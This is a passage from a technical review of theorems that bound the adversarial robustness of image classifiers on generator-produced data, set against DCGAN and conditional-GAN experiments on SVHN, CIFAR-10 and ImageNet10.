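The proof again enlarges a set in latent space. For label 3, let A be the set of latent vectors whose outputs neither classifier labels 3. Enlarging A by t = ω⁻¹(η) adds a strip of vectors whose outputs at least one classifier labels 3. Where both classifiers give label 3, a latent step of at most t changes both labels. The proof discards the rest of the strip, where only one classifier gives label 3. A vector on which the classifiers disagree can be discarded twice, once under f's label and once under h's, which is why the bound is lower by 2δ.

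A more careful count improves this bound. Each label has a set of points that at least one classifier assigns to it. These sets overlap where the classifiers disagree, so their probabilities add up to 1 + δ if the disagreement is exactly δ. The published proof uses only the fact that this sum is at least 1. Keeping the extra δ, and dropping the factor √(π/2) as in the previous section, gives a lower bound of 1 − q − δ(1 + q), where q = exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2). In the example, this raises the guaranteed share from 73% to 81%.

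The condition on label frequencies excludes the common case of two equally frequent labels unless δ = 0, that is, unless the classifiers never disagree on generated data. Fawzi and colleagues adopted the condition to keep the statement simple and note that a more general version is easy to derive.

With three or more labels, the two classifiers may change their answers in different ways. For example, one might read a 3 as a 5 while the other reads it as an 8. The theorem also gives no method for finding the shared perturbation, and an attacker who looks for the shortest perturbation against f may find one that does not affect h. So although the theorem explains why shared perturbations exist, it leaves open why perturbations computed on a substitute so often work on the target.

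A shared perturbation also doesn't have to cause a mistake. In the theorem, h can be the function that gives every image its true label. If f is accurate, many images then have a nearby image for which both the true label and f's label are different, and f may be right about both images. In the terms of the first section, the theorem concerns prediction-change risk and implies nothing about error-region risk.

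### Generators that only approximate the data

The last of the three theorems applies to real images if their distribution is close to the generator's, as measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance W. Each way of pairing random real images with random generated ones that preserves both distributions gives an average distance within pairs. W is the lowest average that any such pairing can achieve or approach.

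Suppose real images form two tight clusters a distance of 10 apart, with half the images in each. If a generator produces perfect images but puts 60% of them in the first cluster, a tenth of its images must be paired with real images in the other cluster, so W is about 1. W thus measures errors in the frequency of images as well as in their quality.

The theorem requires the modulus of continuity ω to be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Every Lipschitz generator satisfies this with ω(t) = Lt. The average unconstrained robustness of real images is then at most

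ω(T) + W, where T = Σᵢ [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢP(Cᵢ)].

T is the previous section's upper bound on the average latent distance to a boundary, and the notation is unchanged. For a Lipschitz generator the resulting bound is LT + W, so an imperfect generator raises the bound by exactly W compared with a perfect one.

The proof pairs each real image with a generated one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If the classifier labels the two differently, the generated image is a successful perturbation of the real one. If it labels them the same, an attacker can move from the real image to the generated one and on to the nearest generator output with a different label. In both cases the perturbation is no longer than the distance within the pair plus the in-distribution robustness of the generated image. On average, the distance is W and the robustness is at most ω(T), because the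 average of a concave function is at most its value at the average.

For K equally likely labels, Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler formula in place of T, ln(4π ln K)/√(2 ln K), which is valid for K of at least 5. It is much looser:

| Number of equal classes K | Exact value of T | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | – |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

For ten classes the simplified limit is more than three times the exact one, and for 1,000 classes more than four times. Part of the difference comes from the last step of the derivation, which drops a square root from a denominator. Before that step the values would be 1.03 and 0.66. The exact value is easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the simplified formula for a particular K. The formula is meant to show that the limit approaches zero as the number of classes grows, if ω(t) also approaches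 zero for small t. The decline is so slow that halving the exact value for 1,000 classes would take several hundred billion classes.

The theorem limits an average, which a few very robust images could dominate, but the same pairing of real and generated images also gives a bound for a share of the data. With ten equal classes, at least half of generated images lie within 0.363L of a differently labelled output. At most a quarter of the pairs are more than 4W apart, since otherwise their average distance would exceed W. At least a quarter of real images therefore lie within 0.363L + 4W of a differently labelled image. For a perfect generator, the 2018 bound puts the same share within 0.158L.

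### Estimates of the Wasserstein distance

These limits are informative only if W is small. The attacks on CIFAR-10 that Liu and Wei studied could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, and their average length was about 1.1. If W is much larger than 1.1, the theorem allows the average real image to resist such attacks, however smooth the generator is.

W is hard to measure for images. Researchers usually estimate it by finding the best pairing between a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. Pinetz, Soukup and Pock (2019), in *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models*, applied this method to two batches of real CIFAR images. The true distance was zero because both batches came from the same distribution, but the estimate was above 20. There are so many possible photographs that even the best match in a limited batch looks quite different.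 The estimate fell as the batches grew, but Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, conclude that an accurate estimate would need impractically large batches.

Even if the pixel values in Pinetz and colleagues' experiment covered twice the range of those in Liu and Wei's, an estimate of 20 would correspond to 10 on Liu and Wei's scale, about nine times the length of a typical attack. An error that large would hide any value of W small enough to be useful.

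Batch estimates can also rank generators in the wrong order. Pinetz and colleagues produced blurred images whose estimated distance from real ones was 16, less than the distance between two batches of real images. Stanczuk and colleagues explain that this happens because a blurred image that averages many photographs is moderately close to all of them, while a sharp photograph is far from nearly every other. They found that a perfect generator, which outputs actual images from the data set, scores worse on average than a collection of cluster centres, which are averages of this kind.

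*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) describes a related failure, found by comparing real images with a mixture of real and GAN images. As GAN images replaced more of the real ones, the estimated pixel distance did not increase, even though the mixture became less realistic. Slightly shifting or rotating a picture can change many pixels without changing its content, so the paper recommends comparing features computed by a trained network instead. The theorem's proof would also work with a distance between features, because it uses only the triangle inequality. But the resulting limit would apply to perturbations measured by their effect on those features, whereas attackers' budgets are usually set in pixels.

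Fawzi and colleagues support their assumption of a good approximation by citing Wasserstein GANs, whose training is meant to minimise W. In these GANs, a second network estimates W, and the generator learns to reduce the estimate. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the quantity minimised in practice does not meaningfully approximate W, so successful training is weak evidence that W is small. Small batches are again part of the problem. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) reports a visible bias when such networks compare two sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64 instead of all at once.

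The average distance from a real image to its nearest generator output is easier to interpret. It cannot exceed W, because any pairing matches each real image with some generator output. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that this distance approaches zero under ideal training conditions. In practice, gradient descent may miss the nearest output and so overestimate the distance. Even a small distance would not show that W is small, because it does not reflect how often the generator produces each kind of image. In the two-cluster example, every real image is a possible generator output, so the average distance to the nearest output is zero, while W is 1.

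## The bound computed for DCGAN on SVHN and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues computed their bound for two trained generators and compared it with the robustness of six classifiers. They attacked generated images instead of real ones, so they did not need to estimate the Wasserstein distance W. The experiment dates from 2018, and newer generators and classifiers have since surpassed the ones they used.

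### The generators and classifiers

Both generators were DCGANs, an early type of GAN built from convolutional layers, with a latent dimension of 100. Fawzi and colleagues trained one on 73,257 SVHN images, resized to 64 × 64 pixels, and the other on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, and the task is to name the digit at the centre.

The classifiers tested on SVHN were a small network with two convolutional layers (LeNet) and two much deeper ones (ResNet-18 and ResNet-101). Those tested on CIFAR-10 were a VGG network, a Wide ResNet, and a Wide ResNet trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

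The robustness measurements come from DeepFool, an attack that approximates nearby decision boundaries as flat and steps towards the closest one. It finds a perturbation that changes the predicted class, but not always the smallest one, so the true robustness may be lower than the measured value.

All the results are 25th percentiles. A result of 3% means that a quarter of the generated images have a differently labelled point within 3% of the average length of an image. Distances in latent space are instead given as a percentage of the average length of a latent vector, which is about 10.

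### A modulus of continuity for most latent vectors

The theorem requires a modulus of continuity that holds for every pair of latent vectors. One small region where the generator changes abruptly could make this modulus very large, even if random latent vectors almost never fall there. Fawzi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probabilistic version that allows exceptions.

For a latent vector z, let s(z) be the largest change in the image that a latent step of length at most δ can produce. The probabilistic modulus ω_κ(δ) is the smallest number α such that the probability that s(z) ≥ α is at most κ. With κ = 0, the modulus allows essentially no exceptions, and the original theorem applies.

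Write p(δ) for the share of latent vectors that the exact form of the 2018 bound places within δ of a boundary. The in-distribution robustness r of a random generated image then satisfies

P(r ≤ ω_κ(δ)) ≥ p(δ) − κ.

For example, with ten equally likely labels and δ = 0.363, at least half of the latent vectors are within δ of a vector with a different label. If κ = 0.25, a step of length δ can change the image by ω_κ(δ) or more for at most a quarter of latent vectors. Even if all of these are within δ of a vector with a different label, at least a quarter of all latent vectors remain whose images are within ω_κ(δ) of a differently labelled output.

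To estimate the modulus, Fawzi and colleagues drew 100 random latent vectors. For each one, they used 1,000 steps of gradient ascent to search for the perturbation of length at most δ that changed the image most. In the example, the estimate of ω_κ(δ) would be a value that at most 25 of the 100 image changes reach or exceed.

The target share of a quarter fixes κ at p(δ) − 0.25, but δ can be any distance of at least 0.158. A longer step δ allows more exceptions but can change each image further. Because the inequality holds for every δ, one can try several values and keep the one that gives the lowest limit.

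### The measured distances

The table gives the 25th-percentile distances as percentages of the average length of a latent vector or an image.

| Data and classifier | Error rate | Latent space | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: theoretical limit** | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
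| **CIFAR-10: theoretical limit** | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The limit in latent space is 0.158 divided by 10 for both data sets, because both have ten classes and a latent dimension of 100.

Every classifier is much less robust than the limits allow. In-distribution robustness is about 11 times lower than the limit on SVHN and 12 to 21 times lower on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues describe the image-space limit for SVHN as non-vacuous because it is only about a third of an image's norm. A perturbation that large would still be clearly visible.

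Adversarial training increased the unconstrained robustness of the Wide ResNet tenfold. Its in-distribution robustness rose by only 40% and its latent robustness by 20%, while its error rate rose from 3.9% to 16.0%. Most of the improvement was therefore against perturbations that move images away from the generator's outputs.

On SVHN, in-distribution robustness is 8.5 times the unconstrained robustness for LeNet, but only 2.2 times for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues connect this to their theorem that the ratio is at most 2 for classifiers that give each image the label of the nearest generator output. They suggest that more complex classifiers come closer to this ratio. On CIFAR-10, however, the ratio rises from about 21 for VGG to 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet, and it drops to 4 only with adversarial training.

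### Where the slack lies

The gap between the limit and the measured in-distribution robustness has two parts. One already exists in latent space, where the generator's smoothness plays no role. The other appears when the bound converts latent distances into image distances. Dividing the total gap by the latent gap gives the size of the second part:

| Classifier | Total gap | Gap in latent space | Gap added by the conversion |
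|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 10.9× | 2.6× | 4.2× |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.6× | 2.6× | 4.4× |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 11.6× | 2.4× | 4.8× |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 20.8× | 6.4× | 3.3× |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 16.9× | 5.3× | 3.2× |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 12.0× | 4.4× | 2.7× |

Fawzi and colleagues concluded from SVHN that the latent-space bound was of the same order of magnitude as the measurements, and they attributed the looser image-space bound to the smoothness assumption. This fits the SVHN figures, but on CIFAR-10 the gap between bound and measurement is larger in latent space than in image space.

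The isoperimetric inequality accounts for little of the latent gap, since the best ten-class partition exceeds the bound by only 24% at small distances. Most of the rest must come from the classifiers' boundaries.

If ten equally likely parallel slabs partition the latent space, a quarter of latent vectors lie within 0.045 of one of the nine flat boundaries. The distances measured on SVHN correspond to latent distances of 0.061 to 0.066, so those classifiers are slightly more robust in latent space than the slabs. The CIFAR-10 distances correspond to 0.025 to 0.036, so those classifiers are less robust than the slabs.

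It may still be impossible to build a CIFAR-10 classifier close to the latent limit, because an accurate classifier must place its boundaries where the generated images change class. If pictures of cats are scattered over many parts of the latent space, a classifier that recognises cats must have many boundaries there.

#### The effective Lipschitz constant

Dividing the image-space limit by the latent-space limit shows how much each generator stretches distances. This ratio, an effective value for the normalised Lipschitz constant L′, is about 23 for SVHN and 6 for CIFAR-10.

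These values assume that the image-space limit came from the shortest allowed latent step, 0.158. If it came from a longer step, the generator stretched less per unit of latent distance, and the values would be lower (about 10 and 2.7 for a step of 0.363). Fawzi and colleagues do not report which step they used, so 23 and 6 are the highest values consistent with their limits. The true Lipschitz constants could still be larger, because the probabilistic modulus excludes the worst latent vectors.

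The bound implies very small perturbations only if L′ is much smaller than √d, which is 10 here. Neither generator meets this condition, since L′ is more than 20 for SVHN and more than 5 for CIFAR-10. The conclusion is the same with the lower values for a step of 0.363. The perturbation of 2L that fools any classifier on at least 83% of the data would still be about twice the average length of an image on SVHN, and more than half the average length on CIFAR-10.

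Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that latent spaces with about 100 dimensions give bounds too large to conflict with the assumption that people are hard to fool. They expect that larger latent spaces might give very small bounds.

### Uneven stretching

A Lipschitz constant L measures how much the generator stretches distances in the direction it stretches most. Suppose a generator multiplies the first latent coordinate by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, so that L = 10. For two equally likely classes, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the data lie within a distance of 6.7 of a boundary.

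A classifier that splits the data by the sign of the first coordinate attains this limit exactly. If it uses the sign of the second coordinate instead, half of the data lie within 0.67 of the boundary. The limit is the same for both classifiers, although the first is ten times as robust as the second.

A classifier of house numbers has to follow the digits, whereas one that only had to be robust could use the first coordinate. Changing the colours of a number and the wall behind it can alter nearly every pixel without changing the digit, while turning a 3 into an 8 may alter only a few strokes. If the latent directions that the generator stretches most control colour, L reflects the large changes in colour, and the boundaries between digits can be much closer to an image than the bound suggests.

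With ten classes, uneven stretching loosens the bound even for classifiers that can ignore the digits. The best partition for ten equal classes, the simplicial cluster, extends in nine latent directions, and its boundaries are far apart in image space only if the generator stretches all nine strongly. If it strongly stretches only one, the most robust partition is roughly ten slabs along that direction. A quarter of the data then lie within 0.045L of a boundary, instead of the 0.158L the theorem allows. The limit is too high by a factor of 3.5, similar to the gaps the conversion added in the experiment.

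The measurements also suggest that boundaries lie across directions that the generator stretches less. Dividing the measured in-distribution distances by the latent ones gives about 5 for SVHN and 2 for CIFAR-10, compared with 23 and 6 for the limits. The comparison is rough because the shortest latent perturbation and the shortest image perturbation may lead to different outputs, and the 25th percentiles may come from different images.

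#### Direct measurements of the stretching

The generator's Jacobian matrix at a latent vector describes how a very small step in each direction changes the image. Its largest and smallest singular values are the largest and smallest factors by which such a step is stretched. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) studied these values in GANs trained with DCGAN's settings. They summarised the values by the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest squared singular value to the smallest.

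For a GAN trained on MNIST, the logarithm of the condition number ranged from about 12 to 20 at different latent vectors. If these are natural logarithms, the generator stretched the most stretched direction at a point between 400 and 22,000 times as much as the least stretched one.

A large ratio could be due to a single direction that has almost no effect. Examining every latent direction gives a more complete picture, and Wang and Ponce (2021) did this for several GANs, including DCGAN, in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*. The squared stretch varied by 5 to 10 orders of magnitude across directions, and a few directions accounted for most of the change in the images. In DCGAN-type generators, roughly the same directions dominated throughout the latent space.

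They measured the change in an image with LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of similarity by comparing the features that a trained network extracts. Their numbers therefore cannot be used in the bound for pixel distances, but they show that this sort of unevenness is typical of such generators.

Wang and Ponce also explain why the differences in stretch between latent directions are easy to overlook. A random step in latent space combines a little of every direction, so its squared stretch is a weighted average over all of them. For 100 dimensions, Wang and Ponce's formula implies that the variance of this average is only about 2% of the variance between the individual directions. Someone who tested a generator with random steps would therefore see similar effects from all of them. The bound, however, uses the changes found by gradient ascent, which searches for the most stretched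 directions.

### Sampling and search errors

The image-space limits are estimates, and the sample of 100 latent vectors is one source of error. If 25 of the 100 sampled vectors are exceptions, the true share of exceptions could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 34%. In the example with a step of 0.363, the limit could then cover anywhere between 16% and 34% of images, instead of exactly a quarter.

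The error is smaller when the step is close to 0.158, because almost no exceptions are allowed at that size. If none of 100 sampled vectors is an exception, the true share of exceptions is probably below 3%, so the limit would still cover at least 22% of the images. Trying several steps and keeping the lowest limit adds another bias, because that limit may be lowest partly due to chance in the sample.

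Gradient ascent may also stop at a local maximum, which would make the estimated modulus too small and the computed limit too low. Some classifier might then be more robust than the limit allows, so 36% and 10% are not certified upper bounds on robustness. The latent limit of 1.6% does not have this problem, because it comes directly from the theorem.

Certified estimates of Lipschitz constants exist, but they can be far too large to be useful here. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) presents a faster method that encloses all possible values of a network's gradients in simple geometric shapes. The method never underestimates the constant, but it can overestimate it because the shapes also contain values that the network cannot produce.

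For a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10, the method gave an average certified constant of 2.11 million over small regions in which each latent coordinate could vary by up to 0.05 in either direction. This constant relates the largest change in any latent coordinate to the sum of the absolute changes in all the pixel values, so it is not directly comparable with L′.

This constant is still loose. It allows a change of 0.05 in the latent coordinates to change the pixel values by a total of about 105,000. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, the total can change by at most 3,072. The certificate therefore gives no information about the distances that matter for the 2018 bound. The only competing certified method that worked at this scale gave a constant more than 20 times larger.

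The result also depends on which trained generator is used. Odena and colleagues trained ten GANs on MNIST that differed only in their random starting values. In about half of them, the condition number rose quickly and stayed high or kept rising, while in the others it rose and then fell. The GANs with high condition numbers often failed to produce one of the ten digits at all.

Every generator that reproduces the data exactly gives a valid bound, and the lowest of these bounds is the tightest. The bound computed from a single DCGAN for each data set may therefore be looser than one from a smoother generator.

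### Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers since 2018

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the classifiers on RobustBench. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench has 20 entries tested against attackers who may move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The most robust is a large Wide ResNet modified with MeanSparse, a method that simplifies a network's internal features after training. It correctly labels 95.51% of unperturbed test images, and 87.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The average accuracy of the 20 entries under attack is 76.36%.

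The newest classifier on RobustBench dates from 2024, so this ranking does not include results published elsewhere in 2025 and 2026. Classifiers have still clearly improved since the 2018 experiment, in which the adversarially trained network misclassified 16.0% of unperturbed images, compared with 4.5% for the MeanSparse network.

Comparing the budget of 0.5 with the theoretical limit of 10% requires expressing it as a share of an image's length, which depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixel values have a mean of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image has a length of about 30, and 0.5 is 1.7% of that.

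On a scale from −1 to 1, where mid-grey counts as zero, all distances double but the typical image length is about 28, so the same perturbation is 3.6% of an image's length. The DCGAN code that Fawzi and colleagues used produces pixel values in this range, so their results probably use this scale, but they do not state it.

| Euclidean distance (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Share of length, scale 0 to 1 | Share of length, scale −1 to 1 |
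|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.4 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 10% | 21% |

The 10% limit thus corresponds to a distance of 1.4 or 3.0, depending on the scale. With perturbations up to the usual size of 0.5, AutoAttack can change the MeanSparse network's label for at most 12.7% of test images, even counting every image the network already mislabels. The distance needed to change the label for a quarter of the images is therefore above 0.5, as far as AutoAttack can detect, but the benchmark does not measure how far above. The result is consistent with the limit but too far from it to test it.

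Some researchers use larger budgets. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), for example, reports tests of a defence against AutoAttack at distances of 0.5 and 1.0. A test of the 2018 limit would need to reach a distance of at least 1.4. If a classifier kept its label for well over three quarters of real images at the limiting distance, the theorem would still be correct, and probably either the estimated limit was too low or the DCGAN was a poor model of real photographs.

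Fawzi and colleagues measured a much lower unconstrained robustness, 0.20%, for their adversarially trained network, but the ratio between that figure and the MeanSparse result can't be used to measure progress. Their figure comes from DeepFool attacks on DCGAN images, whereas the MeanSparse result comes from AutoAttack on photographs. A classifier trained on photographs may be less robust on imperfect imitations of them.

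Results for attackers who can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 are even harder to compare with the limit. Bunzel reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifier against such attackers reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack. These attackers can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, but only by spreading the change over all the pixels. An attacker with the same Euclidean budget could concentrate the change on a few pixels and exceed 8/255 there. A classifier that resists the first kind of attacker is therefore guaranteed to resist Euclidean perturbations only up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem also covers perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel value, but they did not compute the corresponding limit.

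The comparison can also be reversed to find how smooth a generator of CIFAR-10 images can be. If a generator reproduced the CIFAR-10 distribution exactly and AutoAttack found every successful perturbation, at most 12.7% of images would lie within 0.5 of a boundary of the MeanSparse network. For ten equal classes, the theorem implies that at least 12.7% lie within a latent distance of 0.076 of a boundary. The generator's Lipschitz constant would therefore have to be at least 0.5/0.076, or about 6.6, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

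With d = 100 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the minimum of 6.6 for L corresponds to an L′ of at least 4.7, not far below the DCGAN's effective value of 6. The average distance between images gives a much lower minimum for L, about 1.4 for d = 100 and 0.14 for d = 10,000. The minimum of 6.6 applies for every latent dimension, so adding latent coordinates could not bring L below 6.6 for an exact generator of CIFAR-10 images.

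## Conditional generators: one smooth map per class

Many image generators take the desired class, such as cat or ship, as a second input. Such a conditional generator amounts to K generators, g₁ to g_K, one for each class. To produce a data point, it picks class i with probability pᵢ, draws a latent vector z and outputs gᵢ(z). Each gᵢ can be smooth, but the output jumps when the class changes, so the 2018 bound may be uninformative for such data. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that does apply, but it concerns the distance from a data point to the nearest error instead of the nearest decision boundary, so it needs an assumption about how many errors the classifier makes.

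### Jumps between classes

In an example with two classes and a single latent number z, the generators are g₁(z) = −10 + tanh z and g₂(z) = 10 + tanh z. Since tanh z lies between −1 and 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, both generators have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The outputs of g₁ lie between −11 and −9, and those of g₂ between 9 and 11. A classifier that uses only the sign makes no errors, and every data point is more than 18 from the nearest output with a different label. Moving the classes further apart would increase this distance without changing either Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constants of the separate maps and the label frequencies are therefore not enough to bound the distance to a decision boundary.

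A single generator can imitate a conditional one if it has an extra latent coordinate that selects the class. In the example, its output jumps by 20 when that coordinate crosses the threshold between the classes, so the modulus of continuity ω is at least 20 for every latent step, however small. The 2018 theorem therefore gives no bound for distances below 20. Fawzi and colleagues describe conditional generators as non-smooth and suggest that such generators could model natural images without implying that tiny perturbations fool people.

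The probabilistic modulus from the previous section, which ignores a share κ of latent vectors, does not solve the problem. For distances shorter than the gap between classes, every latent vector within t of a threshold is an exception. Because the thresholds divide the latent space into classes, the isoperimetric inequality implies that the probability of these exceptions is at least the probability that the theorem guarantees for the same label frequencies. Subtracting the first from the second therefore leaves no positive lower bound.

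### The local Lipschitz condition

Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires smoothness only within each class, and only around most latent vectors. A generator g meets their condition with constant L, radius ρ and exception rate κ if at least a share 1 − κ of latent vectors z have the following property: for every z′ within ρ of z,

‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖.

This is stricter than the probabilistic modulus, which limits only the largest change that a step of up to a given length can cause. Here the change must be at most L times the length of the step, for every step up to ρ. In return, the single constant L covers a range of perturbation sizes.

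### A bound on error-region risk

Let eᵢ be the share of class i that the classifier mislabels, and let Lᵢ be the local Lipschitz constant of gᵢ. Suppose that η is at most ρLᵢ for every class. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error-region risk at distance η, which is the probability that a wrongly labelled point lies within η of a random data point, is at least

Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + η/Lᵢ) − κ.

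The bound holds even for attackers who can use only outputs of the generator for the data point's own class.

The proof treats each class separately. For class i, let A be the set of latent vectors whose images the classifier mislabels. This set has probability eᵢ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the set of latent vectors within η/Lᵢ of A has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + η/Lᵢ). Since η/Lᵢ is at most ρ, the local Lipschitz condition ensures that moving a latent vector by up to η/Lᵢ moves its image by at most η, except for a share κ of latent vectors. Averaging over the classes, weighted by frequency, gives the result.

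The 2018 proof had to enlarge the complement of each class to avoid counting points twice. Here each class has its own copy of the latent space, so the enlarged error sets cannot overlap. The inequality becomes an equality when, for example, each gᵢ stretches all distances by exactly Lᵢ and the errors in each class form a half-space in its latent space.

Suppose that a classifier mislabels 5% of every class and that η/L = 1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.05) + η/L is −1.645 + 1 = −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) is about 0.26. At least 26% of data points therefore lie within η of an error, which caps robust accuracy at about 74%. Zhang and colleagues round this to 75%.

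The theorem doesn't limit the robustness of a classifier without errors, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity and the bound on its risk is zero. It therefore has to assume a minimum error rate α. The table shows the resulting cap on robust accuracy when every class has the same error rate and κ = 0.

| Error rate in every class | η/L = 0.2 | η/L = 1 | η/L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 91% | 63% |
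| 5% | 93% | 74% | 36% |
| 15% | 80% | 51% | 17% |

When η/L is 0.2, the cap is only slightly below the accuracy on unperturbed data. The isoperimetric inequality has a large effect only when η is comparable to L.

### Where the errors lie

Intrinsic robustness is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a stated class can reach. Zhang and colleagues bound it under two different assumptions. L is the largest of the class constants Lᵢ.

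If the classifier mislabels at least a share α of every class, its robust accuracy is at most

1 + κ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + η/L).

If it mislabels at least a share α of the data as a whole, the limit is

1 + κ − minᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/pᵢ) + η/L),

provided that α is no larger than any pᵢ.

The formula for overall error reflects the most favourable arrangement of errors, in which they all fall in one class. Enlarging a set by a fixed margin increases its probability by a larger factor when that probability is small. With η/L = 1, an error set of 5% grows to at least 26%, about a fivefold increase, while one of 50% grows to at least 84%, which is less than double. So for the same total number of errors, fewer data points need to lie near an error when the errors are concentrated in one class.

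With ten equally frequent classes, the limit on robustness derived from overall error can never fall below 90%, because a classifier could make all its errors in one class and the theorem gives no bound for classes without errors. For an overall error rate of 5% and η/L = 1, the formula gives a limit of 92%. Zhang and colleagues state in an illustration that no classifier with at least 5% risk can exceed 75% robustness at the same η/L. This is correct if each class has an error rate of at least 5%, but not if only the overall rate does.

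Moderately uneven error rates have little effect on the limit. Suppose five classes have an error rate of 2% and the other five have 8%. The theorem with separate error rates gives a limit of 76% at η/L = 1, compared with 74% for equal rates. A bound computed from a classifier's actual error rates would therefore usually be closer to the formula for errors in every class.

### Dohmatob's theorem for separate classes

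Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, had already proved a bound for each class separately. It requires the class distribution to satisfy a transport inequality: any distribution that is far from it in Wasserstein distance must also differ greatly from it in relative entropy. If a class is the image of a standard Gaussian under a map with Lipschitz constant L, it meets this requirement with L as the noise level. For a classifier with error rate e on the class, the theorem applies to distances η of at least L√(2 ln(1/e)) and limits robust accuracy on the class to

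exp(−(η − L√(2 ln(1/e)))² / 2L²).

For Gaussian latent vectors, this is much weaker than Zhang and colleagues' bound. With an error rate of 5%, it gives no limit below a distance of 2.45L. At 3L it limits robust accuracy to 86%, while the isoperimetric inequality gives 9%. It does, however, also cover classes that do not come from a generator, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. The 2018 theorem is not quite a special case of Dohmatob's theorem, although Dohmatob presents it as one. It also limits classifiers without errors, for which the distance in Dohmatob's theorem is infinite. Its classes can also consist of separate pieces, so they need not be Lipschitz images of a whole Gaussian. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives later bounds that depend only on properties of the class distributions, such as their moments and the lightness of their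 tails.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant by sampling

Zhang and colleagues computed their limits for two conditional GANs. ACGAN produced 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits in the style of MNIST from 100 latent coordinates and a code for the digit. BigGAN produced photographs from 120 latent coordinates. Zhang and colleagues used ten of its ImageNet classes, chosen to match those of CIFAR-10, reduced the images from 128 × 128 to 32 × 32 pixels, and called the resulting data set ImageNet10. BigGAN normally draws its latent vectors from a truncated Gaussian, but they used a standard Gaussian to match the theory.

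They estimated the local Lipschitz constant of each class by sampling:

1. Draw 1,000 latent vectors.
2. For each one, draw 2,000 random neighbours within a radius of 0.5.
3. Divide the image distance to each neighbour by the latent distance, and keep the largest ratio for each latent vector.
4. Take the value that 99.9% of these 1,000 ratios do not exceed, which corresponds to κ = 0.001.

The estimates ranged from 7.8 to 11.0 for the ten digits and from 9.4 to 14.9 for the ten photograph classes. Since ρ is 0.5, the smallest estimate allows perturbations of up to 3.9, so the theorem covers the distances of 1, 2 and 3 used in the experiments.

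Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure underestimates the true constant, because random neighbours can miss the directions in which the image changes most. For example, a linear generator with 100 latent coordinates might stretch one direction by a factor of L and map all the others to zero. A random direction typically has a component of only about 0.1 along the stretched one. Even the largest of two million such components is a little under 0.5, so the procedure would return less than half of L. It would return the exact value for a linear generator that stretches all directions equally, but Wang and Ponce found that real generators stretch their latent directions very unevenly.

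If the neighbours are spread evenly through the ball, nearly all of them lie close to its surface, because a ball in 100 dimensions has almost no volume near its centre. The estimate then relies almost entirely on steps of about 0.5 and may miss sharp changes over shorter distances. Fawzi and colleagues' gradient ascent at least searches for the largest change.

Underestimating L makes η/L too large and the computed limit on robust accuracy too low. The published limits are therefore not certified, and the true limits may be higher.

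However, the effect on the published numbers is small. On ImageNet10 with η = 3, an L of 14.9 gives a limit of 79.9%, and doubling L raises it only to 82.6%. No value of L could raise the limit above 85.1%, because the calculation assumes an error rate of 15%.

Zhang and colleagues also remark that if L were constant, robustness would be unachievable for high-dimensional data, even against perturbations that grow more slowly than the dimension. This remark has the same weakness as the 2018 draft's argument about dimension, because the theorem does not guarantee that L stays constant as the dimension grows.

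### Limits and measured robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated images instead of real ones, so that the training data came from the same distribution the bounds apply to. They generated 60,000 digit images and 50,000 photographic images for training, plus 10,000 of each for testing.

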